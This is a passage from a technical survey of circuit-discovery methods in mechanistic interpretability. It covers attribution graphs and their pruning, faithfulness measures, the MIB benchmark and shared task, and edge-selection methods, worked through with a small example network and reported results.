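where a_s is the activation of the source feature and w(s→t) is the linear weight between the two features in the local replacement model. For per-layer transcoders, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) writes this weight as a product of three parts: the source's decoder vector, a matrix for everything between the two features, and the target's encoder vector. With frozen attention and normalisation, the middle matrix contains only linear steps through the residual stream and the attention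 heads. A cross-layer feature writes at several layers, so its weight is the sum of such products over all the layers it writes to before reaching the target.

Because these steps are linear, the weights of the edges into a feature add up exactly to the feature's value before the threshold. In the example network, the edge x→a has weight 1, which is x's contribution to a. EAP gave the same edge a score of 2, which is its effect on y. An attribution graph records only direct contributions, so working out a feature's effect on the answer requires following the paths between them.

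One backward pass from a target node gives all its incoming edges, so the amount of computation grows with the number of active features. To save time, a program can start at the logits and always process the most influential unexplored feature next. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* stops after the 7,500 most influential features.

In the graph for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, one path estimates the size of the sum. Another contains a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which promotes answers ending in 5. Both paths feed into features for 95. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. When they reversed the features for the final 9, it answered 91, although adding 6 to 6 in the last column would give 92, and they warn against reading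 too much into such exact numbers.

### Pruning by influence

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues reduce the graph by estimating each node's influence on the output through all paths together:

1. Replace every edge weight with its absolute value, then divide it by the total of all the edges into the same target. In the resulting matrix A, the entry A[t, s] is the share of t's input that comes from s, so the entries for each target add up to 1.
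2. Add up the paths of every length. The matrix A² contains the two-edge paths, A³ the three-edge paths, and so on, with each path's strength equal to the product of its shares. The sum is B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix. It has finitely many terms because the graph has no cycles.
3. Take the rows of B that belong to the logits and average them, weighting each by the probability of its token. This gives every node's influence on the output.
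4. Sort the nodes by influence and keep the highest until they account for 80% of the total.
5. Recalculate A and the influences for the remaining graph. Score each edge by its share of the target's input times the target's influence, and keep the highest until they account for 98% of the total. A logit counts with its own probability.

In the example network, the absolute weights into y are 2, 2, 3 and 0.1, which add up to 7.1. Every other node has only one incoming edge, so that edge has a share of 1.

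| Node | Calculation | Influence on y |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 / 7.1 | 0.28 |
| b | 2 / 7.1 | 0.28 |
| d | 3 / 7.1 | 0.42 |
| c | 1 × 3 / 7.1 | 0.42 |
| x | (2 + 2 + 3 + 0.1) / 7.1 | 1 |

Nodes a and b have equal influence, although a raises y by 2 and b lowers it by 2. The ranking ignores the signs of the edges, but the finished drawing keeps them. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero as an alternative, which would give b no influence.

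The result depends on the threshold. Nodes x, c and d account for 77% of the total influence, and adding a or b would bring it to 88%, so a threshold of 80% removes both a and b. The edge step then removes x→y, which leaves the chain x→c→d→y. Its output is 3, very close to the full output of 3.1, but only because the missing effects of a and b cancel. A threshold of 90% keeps one of these two tied nodes, whichever is sorted first. The remaining nodes then give an output of 5.1 if a is kept, or 1.1 if b is kept.

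Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature on 20 real prompts and found that the influence measure predicted the change in the output better than either the direct edge to the logits or the feature's activation. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* uses a simpler rule, deleting every edge whose absolute weight is below a fixed cutoff. This rule doesn't require a matrix, but it keeps strong edges into features that have no effect on the answer.

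### Measuring how much a graph explains

Error nodes have no incoming edges, because nothing explains where an error came from. Following influence back from the output therefore always ends at either a token embedding or an error node. The replacement score is the share that ends at the embeddings:

replacement = influence of embeddings / (influence of embeddings + influence of error nodes)

The completeness score is the average share of each node's direct incoming weight that comes from features or embeddings instead of error nodes, with nodes that influence the output more counting for more. It is unrelated to the completeness criterion of Wang and colleagues, which tests whether a circuit has left out a mechanism.

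If the transcoder had no feature for c in the example network, d's whole input would come from an error node. The error's influence on y would be 0.42. The influence of x on y, which is the replacement score, would fall to 0.58, because an error node early in a path removes the whole path from that score. The completeness score would be 0.79, because it still counts the edge from d to y as explained even though the source of d's input is unknown.

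The same gap appears in real graphs. The research model continues "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". For this prompt, the cross-layer transcoder's graph has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Per-layer transcoders reach almost the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. They explain most single steps, but the unexplained part of each step accumulates over a longer path.

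Pruning lowers both scores, because the removed nodes now count as errors. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG":

| Node threshold | Completeness score | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 236 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 137 |
| 0.8 (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 27 |

On average, the default settings leave about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. Ameisen and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand and describe them as arbitrary, so a mechanism that appears at only one setting is somewhat suspect.

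### Open models and image models

In a joint report from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe how other groups rebuilt the method for models that anyone can download. Cross-layer transcoders generally gave higher replacement scores than per-layer ones on GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 1B, even with similar numbers of parameters, but the difference was not dramatic. They recommend training a transcoder with five to ten times as many active features as the finished graph should contain, then pruning the rest.

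One of their results shows that a model can imitate a network better without explaining it better. They fine-tuned a set of GPT-2 transcoders to bring the whole replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score got slightly worse, dropping from 0.723 to 0.705.

The circuit-tracer library of Hanna and colleagues made the method widely available. It can handle models of up to 14 billion parameters, whereas earlier open tools for feature circuits stopped at 2 billion. By default it traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if a smaller set covers 95% of the probability. People without programming experience can use it through Neuronpedia, a website where users had generated more than 7,000 graphs by the time of the joint report. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a newer library for cross-layer transcoders and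 their graphs.

On small open models, the graphs tend to confirm fairly simple mechanisms. Given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Gemma 2 2B activates features for Texas and then features that promote "Austin", but the graph also contains direct paths from Dallas to Austin that skip the intermediate step. *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, re-examined the greater-than task in GPT-2 small using a transcoder with 589,824 features.

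The method has also spread beyond text. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* applies it to Gemma 3 4B, which accepts both images and text, although human experts still derive the final circuit from each graph. *DifFRACT* (2026) adapts it to image generators that start from random noise and remove it step by step. In two versions of the FLUX.1 generator, the most influential features were those that process the text prompt early in generation and those that process the image later on.

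*DifFRACT* also used the graphs to choose groups of features to edit, to override the colour a generator tends to give an object. Editing features chosen from the graph corrected the colour more often, and ruined the object less often, than editing features chosen because they were active at the same time. The results were weaker on another generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where the edits still destroyed a third of the objects.

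### Grouping features into supernodes

A pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes, many with nearly the same role. In the graph for the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the research model completes with "DAG", three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, and all three features have positive edges to the same later features. Ameisen and colleagues combine such features into a supernode, which they label and treat as a single unit.

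The edge between two supernodes is an average of the normalised edges between their members. Members that receive most of their input from outside the group get more weight in this average. Otherwise, members that mainly pass a signal to each other would make the group's outside inputs look weaker than they are.

Supernodes partly compensate for features that are too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Each feature covered only some of the contexts in which the model uses the word, and larger transcoders split the contexts even more finely.

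The grouping depends on what the researcher wants to show. Features may belong together because they respond to similar text, promote similar tokens or have similar edges. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically by their decoder vectors or their connections, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. Users of circuit-tracer also pin and group nodes by hand. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes reducing this work with an automatic clustering method that produces labeled supernodes for display on Neuronpedia.

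Published diagrams usually show only some supernodes, and often leave out necessary but uninteresting features, such as one that activates when the prompt is a maths problem. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain. The replacement and completeness scores therefore apply to the underlying graph, not to the diagram.

### What the graphs leave out

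Attribution graphs freeze the attention patterns, so they do not show why a head attended to a particular token, even when that is the whole mechanism. In "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally" because certain heads attend to the token that followed "Aunt" earlier. The graph shows only that information about "Sally" reached the output, which is already obvious from the prediction. Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B for the year in which World War II ended, the graph traced the answer to the letter B in the list but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

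An attention score is the product of a query and a key, so explaining it requires pairs of features, one from the query and one from the key. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) trains separate transcoders for the queries and keys of GPT-2. About 10 to 20 features are active on each side, which gives 100 to 400 feature pairs for every two token positions in every head. Using these pairs makes attention explainable in principle but produces far larger graphs.

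Error nodes also leave gaps in the explanation, especially on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software in a request with scrambled spelling and capitals, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the features for refusal. The graphs also show only active features by default. A model may give an answer because something switched off a feature that would have made it decline, but the graph doesn't show that feature.

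Even a graph without errors would describe the replacement model, which may compute the same activations in a different way from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both models in the same way and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 is a perfect match), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Lindsey and colleagues give addition as a possible example of the two models working differently. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, but attribution graphs for addition show features that work like entries in a lookup table, and no helix. Transcoders are trained to preserve the information in the activations, but not their geometry.

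### Neurons or features?

Using the network's own neurons as nodes would avoid the error terms and the substitute model. Ameisen and colleagues tested neurons in 2025 and found them clearly worse than transcoder features on all their measures. Several studies in 2026 re-examined this comparison.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* argues that earlier comparisons measured neurons in the wrong place, often at the MLP layer's output, after its second weight matrix has mixed the neurons together. Using the activations before that matrix made circuits for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller. With RelP as the scoring method, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the behaviour.

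That result shows that circuits made of neurons can be as small as those made of sparse autoencoder features. The experiment did not include cross-layer transcoders, so it doesn't show how neurons compare with them. The task was also simple, although the paper reports a second case in which small sets of neurons carry out the step from a city to its state, and changing those neurons changes the capital that the model names. RelP freezes attention patterns, so neuron graphs built with it, like the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, don't explain how those patterns are formed.

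Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* makes the much broader claim that most neurons that seem to mix concepts have one main meaning and have developed related ones from it. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In*, whose example of a car feature spread over dog neurons helped convince the field that networks pack unrelated concepts together. He now considers that a misreading because no later neuron uses the combination.

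A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B supports the essay's argument. It treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the figures depend on what counts as one thing.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Nanda thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and that several of the essay's examples still look like mixtures. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports another concern, that even if a label captures some of what a neuron does, it is hard to guarantee that nothing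 is missing, especially when neurons act in combination.

Two later studies provide firmer evidence than the audit. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on each pass, which raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Another model, given written descriptions of neurons, was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages in which a neuron would fire from random text. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

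Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. Because an attribution graph covers one prompt at a time, a neuron can have several meanings across all text and still be a clear node in a single graph, provided that only one of them is involved. Nanda's objection applies more strongly to a description of the whole network, where a label has to hold on every input.

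Neuron graphs may also get harder to read as models grow. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to prevent the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose about twentyfold. Replacing transcoder features with neurons removes the error nodes, but most of the nodes and edges in a large model's graph must still be pruned before anyone can read it.

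## Choosing which edges to keep

After scoring the edges, a researcher still has to decide which ones to keep in the circuit. The same scores can produce a faithful circuit or a poor one, depending on the selection method.

### Two versions of the problem

Let G be the set of all edges in the computation graph and C the set of edges in the circuit. Edges outside C carry their corrupted values. Let D(C) be the average gap between the circuit's output and the full network's. A search can then aim for either of two things:

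- **Fewest edges:** minimise |C| subject to D(C) ≤ ε, where ε is the largest acceptable gap.
- **Greatest faithfulness:** minimise D(C) subject to |C| ≤ k, where k is the edge budget.

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, use the budget version and measure the gap with KL divergence. They write the budget as a minimum sparsity, 1 − |C|/|G| ≥ c, so c = 0.99 lets the circuit keep at most 1% of the edges.

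The example network has 2⁸ = 256 possible sets of edges, few enough to check them all. Its full output is 3.1. If a circuit's output can differ from this by up to 0.2, the smallest circuit is the chain x→c→d→y, which has three edges and an output of 3. If the output must match exactly, the smallest circuit adds x→y to the chain, for a total of four edges. GPT-2 small has roughly 10⁹⁶⁰⁰ possible sets of edges, and finding the best one is computationally hard in general. Practical methods therefore look for a good circuit that may not be the best.

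With a threshold of 0.5, ACDC kept seven edges of the example network, although the three-edge chain comes within 0.1 of the full output. Deleting a single edge on the path through a or b changes the output by about 2, so ACDC kept both paths, even though deleting them together would not change the output.

### Keeping the highest scores

The simplest method ranks the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keeps the top k. In the example network, the EAP scores put the chain through c and d first and x→y last, with the paths through a and b tied in between. If a's edges come before b's, the circuit grows as follows:

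| Edges kept | Path just completed | Output | Share of full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | x→c→d→y | 3 | 97% |
| 5 | x→a→y | 5 | 161% |
| 7 | x→b→y | 3 | 97% |
| 8 | x→y | 3.1 | 100% |

The curve rises, falls and rises again because the output is a sum of positive and negative contributions. Adding *a* raises the output well above the full network's, and adding *b* cancels that. A larger circuit can therefore be less faithful than a smaller one. Testing at a single size can mislead, since this ranking looks poor at five edges but excellent at three or seven.

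The ranking also never produces the exact four-edge circuit. The edge x→y has the lowest score, so it comes last, although the chain needs it to reach 3.1. An edge with a high score has a large effect in the full network but may not improve a particular small circuit.

### Growing the circuit backwards

Picking edges purely by rank can leave loose ends. With a budget of four, the fourth edge in the example might be a→y. It carries nothing useful, because a's own input is still corrupted. Hanna and colleagues avoided most loose ends by growing the circuit from the output:

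1. Start with the output node alone.
2. Look at all edges that lead into a node already in the circuit, and add the one with the highest absolute score. Its sending node joins the circuit.
3. Repeat until the budget is used up.
4. Delete any nodes and edges that do not lie on a path from the input to the output.

With a budget of four edges, this procedure adds d→y, c→d, x→c and then a→y. The last step deletes a→y because nothing feeds into a. This leaves the three-edge chain x→c→d→y and one edge of the budget unused.

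Backward growth guarantees a connected circuit, but there is little evidence that it gives a more faithful one. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, compared it with plain ranking on three tasks in GPT-2 small and found similar results. For a circuit of 300,000 edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with 386,713 edges, plain ranking took less than 0.1 seconds and backward growth took 730. (Both methods are sometimes called "greedy", which can make papers hard to compare.)

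### Learned masks: Edge Pruning

Rankings and backward growth both score edges first and select them afterwards. Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, instead searches for the set of edges directly. It gives each edge from j to i a mask z_ji between 0 and 1 and leaves the network's weights unchanged. The input to component i becomes

sum over all earlier components j of [z_ji · y_j + (1 − z_ji) · ỹ_j]

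where y_j is the output of component j in the masked network and ỹ_j is its output on the corrupted input. A mask of 1 keeps the edge and a mask of 0 replaces its signal with the corrupted one. To give every component its own mixture, the program has to store the outputs of all earlier components separately instead of adding them into a single residual stream, which takes more memory.

Training adjusts the masks by gradient descent to bring the circuit's predictions close to the full network's, while a penalty pushes the number of open masks towards the target. A mask of 0.4 would be hard to interpret, so the method makes intermediate values rare. It computes a value s between 0 and 1 from a learned number and some random noise, stretches it, and cuts off the ends:

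z = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1))

Every s below about 0.08 gives a mask of exactly 0, and every s above about 0.92 gives exactly 1. After training, the program rounds the remaining masks to 0 or 1.

With one mask per edge, the output of the example network on the clean input is

y = 3z₁z₂z₃ + 2z₄z₅ − 2z₆z₇ + 0.1z₈

where z₁ to z₃ belong to the chain through c and d, z₄ and z₅ to the path through a, z₆ and z₇ to the path through b, and z₈ to x→y. The masks multiply along each path, so training judges edges in combination. It can find the exact four-edge circuit by closing the masks for a and b together. That is an advantage over ACDC, but it also shows the weakness of optimising for faithfulness alone. The four-edge circuit is perfectly faithful and leaves out two real paths, so it would fail the completeness test.

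On a version of the Mary-and-John task with several sentence templates, Edge Pruning found a circuit with 2.65 times fewer edges than the next-best method's, at the same faithfulness. With 100,000 examples, it was faster and more accurate than earlier methods. It also exactly recovered the circuits of two small transformers compiled from known programs.

The largest test was on Code Llama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges. Bhaskar and colleagues had it evaluate expressions such as "((not not True) and False) or True", either after a written instruction or after a few solved examples. For each kind of prompt, a circuit of roughly 1,500 edges, about 0.04% of the total, matched the full model's performance. Each circuit also worked well with the other kind of prompt, and 62.7% of the smaller circuit's edges were also in the larger one. These results suggest that the model uses much the same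 mechanism for both.

A circuit of 1,500 edges is still very hard to read, and the researchers worked out only parts of it. The search used 32 H100 GPUs. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* reports that EAP is faster on small datasets, and suggests running a quick method like EAP first to narrow the search.

### Scores first, masks second

*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) tests that combination. The method scores every edge with EAP, discards only the edges with very low scores, and runs Edge Pruning on the rest. Gu, Nair and colleagues tested it on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, with circuits that kept about 6% of the edges. They measured accuracy against the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand.

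| Method | Accuracy | Logit difference | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.698 | 3.13 | 4 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.772 | 3.48 | 2,921 s |
| Hybrid | 0.759 | 3.42 | 1,579 s |

The hybrid took 46% less time than Edge Pruning and lost very little accuracy. It also kept four "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject), which stop later heads from copying the repeated name. These heads work with others, and EAP alone scored them too low to be included in a small circuit. The hybrid's generous first cut kept them, so Edge Pruning could then detect their joint effect.

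The main risk is in the first cut, because an edge that EAP wrongly scores at zero, like the one into the flat unit min(z, 1), is removed permanently. Gu and colleagues did not tune the cutoff and tested only one task on one small model, so it's unclear how often this happens on other tasks and models.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

These comparisons use different tasks, circuit sizes and measures of success. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) designed the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to make methods comparable. Its circuit track uses GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are Mary-and-John sentences, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions whose answer is stated in the prompt, and school science questions. Each input comes with fixed corrupted versions, and a private test set contains names and objects absent from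 the public data.

For a circuit C in a network N, the benchmark defines faithfulness as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference between the clean input's right answer and the corrupted input's, and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which every edge is corrupted. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the full network. Values above 1 are possible, as the example network showed.

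Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers were using "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some wanted the parts that help the network get the right answer, and others wanted all the parts that affect the answer, including harmful ones. They therefore defined two measures. Both use circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them:

- **CPR**, the circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve of f against circuit size. Higher is better.
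- **CMD**, the circuit-model distance, is the area between that curve and the line f = 1. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.

In the example network, the order in which a method adds edges affects the two measures differently. All three orders below begin with the chain x→c→d→y. The areas cover all circuit sizes from zero to eight edges.

| Order after the chain | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, x→y | 0.83 | 0.48 |
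| b, a, x→y | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| a, x→y, b | 0.92 | 0.56 |

Putting b before a lowers CPR sharply. It barely changes CMD, because an output of 1 is about as far below 3.1 as 5 is above it. The last order ranks edges by their signed scores, which puts the harmful path last and gives the best CPR but the worst CMD.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects to CMD because a method that correctly identifies strong negative components will add them early, which lowers f and makes CMD worse. The objection is fair for circuits of intermediate size, where the method may add a negative component before the positive ones that balance it.

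Like CPR, CMD gives most weight to large circuits, because half of the horizontal axis lies between 50% and 100% of the edges and only a twentieth lies below 5%. A method that recovered nothing with circuits of up to 2% of the edges, but matched the network perfectly from 5% upwards, would have a CMD of about 0.03. That is as good as the leading methods on several tasks. In GPT-2 small, 2% is about 640 edges, already more than most people could interpret.

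EAP-IG did best on average among the methods that Mueller and colleagues tested. Its CMD ranged from 0.00 on arithmetic to 0.22 on the harder science questions, whereas random circuits scored about 0.7. Circuits made of whole nodes did much worse, since including a node counts as including all its outgoing edges.

Patching every edge exactly did not always give the best results. It scored 0.02 on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the method is so slow. They also note that even an exact score measures the effect of removing one edge alone, while extracting a circuit means removing thousands together.

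### The 2025 shared task

In 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop held a competition on the benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*).

One team kept the EAP-IG scores and improved the selection. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task: Improving Circuit Faithfulness via Better Edge Selection*, first checked how stable the scores were. Across ten samples of the data, 9.1% of the edges in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task had a positive score in some samples and a negative one in others. For Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions, the figure was 6.5%. They then tried three changes:

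- **Bootstrapping** recalculates the scores on ten random resamples of the data. It keeps an edge only if the confidence interval for its average score lies clearly on one side of zero.
- **A positive-negative ratio** reserves a fixed share of the budget for the edges with the highest positive scores. Absolute scores decide the rest.
- **An integer linear program** replaces backward growth. It finds the set of at most k edges with the highest total score, provided that every node in the circuit has an incoming and an outgoing edge (except the input and output nodes, which need only one of the two).

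The integer program avoids the wasted edge in the example network. With a budget of four, it can't include a→y without also including x→a, so it completes the chain with x→y and gets the exact output of 3.1. With a budget of five, however, it selects both the chain and the path through a, because their total score is highest, and the output rises to 5. The program finds the highest possible total score, but that doesn't guarantee a faithful circuit.

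Nikankin and colleagues saw the same thing in real models. The integer program achieved a much higher total score than backward growth, but its circuits were hardly more faithful. Combined with the positive-negative ratio, it improved CMD on GPT-2 small from 0.0308 to 0.0294 but worsened it on Gemma-2 from 0.0658 to 0.0760. They conclude that better edge scores may be needed before better selection can help. The program also becomes very slow on large graphs.

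Bootstrapping had larger effects, and they depended on the measure. In Qwen-2.5 on the Mary-and-John task, it improved CPR on the validation data from 2.26 to 2.62 but made CMD much worse, raising it from 0.025 to 0.285. For that model, bootstrapping is therefore useful for finding the parts that support the right answer, but not for reproducing the model's behaviour. In Gemma-2, it improved both measures on the same task.

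Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task: Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods*, combined several methods. Their parallel ensemble averages the scores from EAP and two versions of EAP-IG. Their sequential ensemble uses EAP-IG scores as the starting masks for Edge Pruning, which then refines them. The hybrid ensemble averages all four sets of scores. These are the private test results, averaged over three combinations of model and task:

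| Method | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG alone | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Parallel ensemble | 1.59 | 0.04 |
| Sequential ensemble | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 1.83 | 0.03 |

Averaging similar gradient scores did not improve the results here. The gain came from Edge Pruning and appears only in the circuit performance ratio (CPR). A third team scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. On the Mary-and-John task, its method did well in GPT-2 small, with a circuit-model distance (CMD, where lower is better) of 0.02, but its CMD in Qwen-2.5 was 0.57.

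Arad and colleagues found that the best method depended on the measure. They did not compare running times, so a small improvement may have required a lot of computation. MAttr has since achieved the best CPR score.

### Circuits for a single answer

The benchmark's circuits describe how a model performs a task in general. Wu and Barez wanted to explain one answer to one question, as attribution graphs do, but in the original model and without transcoders. They call the result a query circuit.

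Ordinary selection works badly when the scores come from a single sentence. In GPT-2 small, a 1,000-edge circuit based on scores from many Mary-and-John sentences recovered about 65% of the model's performance, while circuits of the same size based on a single sentence recovered less than 50% on average. Wu and Barez attribute this to noisy gradients and the neglect of interactions between edges. Averaging over many sentences lowers the scores of edges that scored high by accident, which isn't possible with only one sentence.

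The problem was worse on harder questions. On the astronomy section of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, EAP-IG had to keep about 100,000 of the 386,713 edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct before it did better than choosing edges at random. Using more steps along the gradient path did not help.

The usual faithfulness score also breaks down on single questions. It divides by the difference between the model's performance on the original and the corrupted question, and for one question that difference can be tiny. In one case, the model's preference for the right answer was −0.04 on the original question and −0.16 on the corrupted one, while the circuit's was 0.10. The ordinary score was 2.15, a number with no clear meaning. Wu and Barez replaced it with normalized deviation faithfulness (NDF):

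NDF = 1 − min(|L(M) − L(C)| / |L(M) − L(M′)|, 1)

where L(M) is the full model's performance on the question, L(C) is the circuit's, and L(M′) is the full model's on the corrupted question. NDF always lies between 0 and 1 and treats overshooting and undershooting alike. The circuit in this case gets 0, because it misses the model's performance by more than the whole difference between the two questions. In the example network, the five-edge circuit with 161% of the output would get 0.39.

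To find better circuits, Wu and Barez use the fact that small changes in wording change which edges rank highest. Their best-of-N method has three steps:

1. Write up to nine paraphrases of the question. For MMLU, GPT-4o rewrites the question and leaves the options alone.
2. Calculate EAP-IG scores separately for the original and for each paraphrase.
3. Build one circuit of the required size from each set of scores, test all of them on the original question, and keep the one with the highest NDF.

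Across nine MMLU subjects, the best circuits with 5,000 edges (1.3% of the total) had an average NDF of about 0.6, which Wu and Barez describe as recovering about 60% of the model's performance on a question. Ordinary EAP-IG needed about 200,000 edges to reach the same level. Averaging the scores over the paraphrases did not work, possibly because it lowers the scores of edges that matter only for the original wording. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, circuits of 5,000 edges reached an NDF of only 0.4, but they contained just 0.3% of that model's edges.

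Choosing the best of ten circuits by NDF and then reporting its NDF inflates the score. To see by how much, Wu and Barez took the best of ten random circuits, whose NDF stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges. Selection therefore explains only a small part of the reported NDF.

It is less certain that the winning circuit is *the* mechanism behind the answer. For one Mary-and-John sentence, Wu and Barez compared seven circuits of 500 edges: one from many sentences, one from the sentence itself and five from its paraphrases. Only 66 edges appeared in all seven. These are good candidates for a common mechanism, but many of the others depend on the wording used to compute the scores.

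There is some evidence that a higher NDF makes a circuit more useful. In GPT-2 small, Wu and Barez looked for gender-related features in the best and worst circuits for 32 sentences on which the model showed strong gender bias. Switching off the features from the best circuits reduced the bias by 0.81 logits on average, compared with 0.23 for those from the worst. The method takes 132 seconds per question, compared with about 10 for EAP-IG, and so far explains only single-token answers.

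### Training a network to recognise circuits

Every method so far starts from scratch with each new model and task. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, asked whether a program could learn from known circuits what circuits generally look like. Their method, Graph Circuit Learning, trains a graph neural network, which takes a graph as input and passes information between neighbouring nodes.

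The method first builds a new graph in which each edge of the computation graph becomes a node, and two nodes are linked if a signal can travel along one edge and then the other. Each node gets six pieces of data, including the clean and corrupted signals on its edge and the gradient at the edge's receiving end. EAP multiplies much the same quantities together. The graph network then estimates the probability that each edge belongs to the circuit.

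Training requires examples whose correct circuits are known, and nobody has these for ordinary language models. Tan and colleagues used small transformers that other researchers had trained to carry out known programs, and added eight of their own. After removing cases whose programs or circuits were too similar, they trained on 25 cases and tested on 16 others. The largest test graph had 1,520 edges.

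The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen circuit edge ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Graph Circuit Learning had a median of 0.946, which fell to 0.926 when the researchers removed the links that let edges exchange information. They also adapted PGExplainer, an existing tool for explaining graph neural networks, which learns a separate mask for each case and needs no known circuits. It reached 0.950, and EAP-IG scored higher than both methods.

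A method can have a high AUROC and still choose a poor circuit, because the true circuit typically contains only about 6% of the edges. The next table therefore gives median results for circuits no larger than the true one. Precision is the share of chosen edges that are correct, and recall is the share of correct edges found. CMD is an average over the test cases.

| Method | Precision | Recall | CMD |
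|---|---|---|---|
| Graph Circuit Learning | 0.534 | 0.462 | 0.179 |
| Same, without links | 0.381 | 0.300 | 0.190 |
| PGExplainer | 0.500 | 0.487 | 0.105 |
| ACDC | 0.708 | 0.562 | 0.043 |
| EAP | 0.600 | 0.586 | 0.168 |
| EAP-IG | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.054 |

The links clearly help, so the arrangement of edges contains information not captured by scoring each edge separately. The older methods still find better circuits. ACDC has the highest precision and the lowest CMD on these small graphs, though it is the slowest of the older methods on large models. Tan and colleagues call their results preliminary and limit their conclusions to transformers with known circuits. For ordinary language models, a trained selector would also have to handle graphs hundreds of times larger than any in the test.

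## Connecting chosen inputs and outputs: shortest paths, Steiner trees and Wiener connectors

Researchers sometimes want to explain a specific answer, such as how the word "Dallas" in a prompt leads to "Austin", rather than how a model performs a whole task. They can then fix the endpoints in advance and look for a small subgraph that joins them. Graph theorists call the chosen nodes terminals, and a connected subgraph that contains all of them is a connector.

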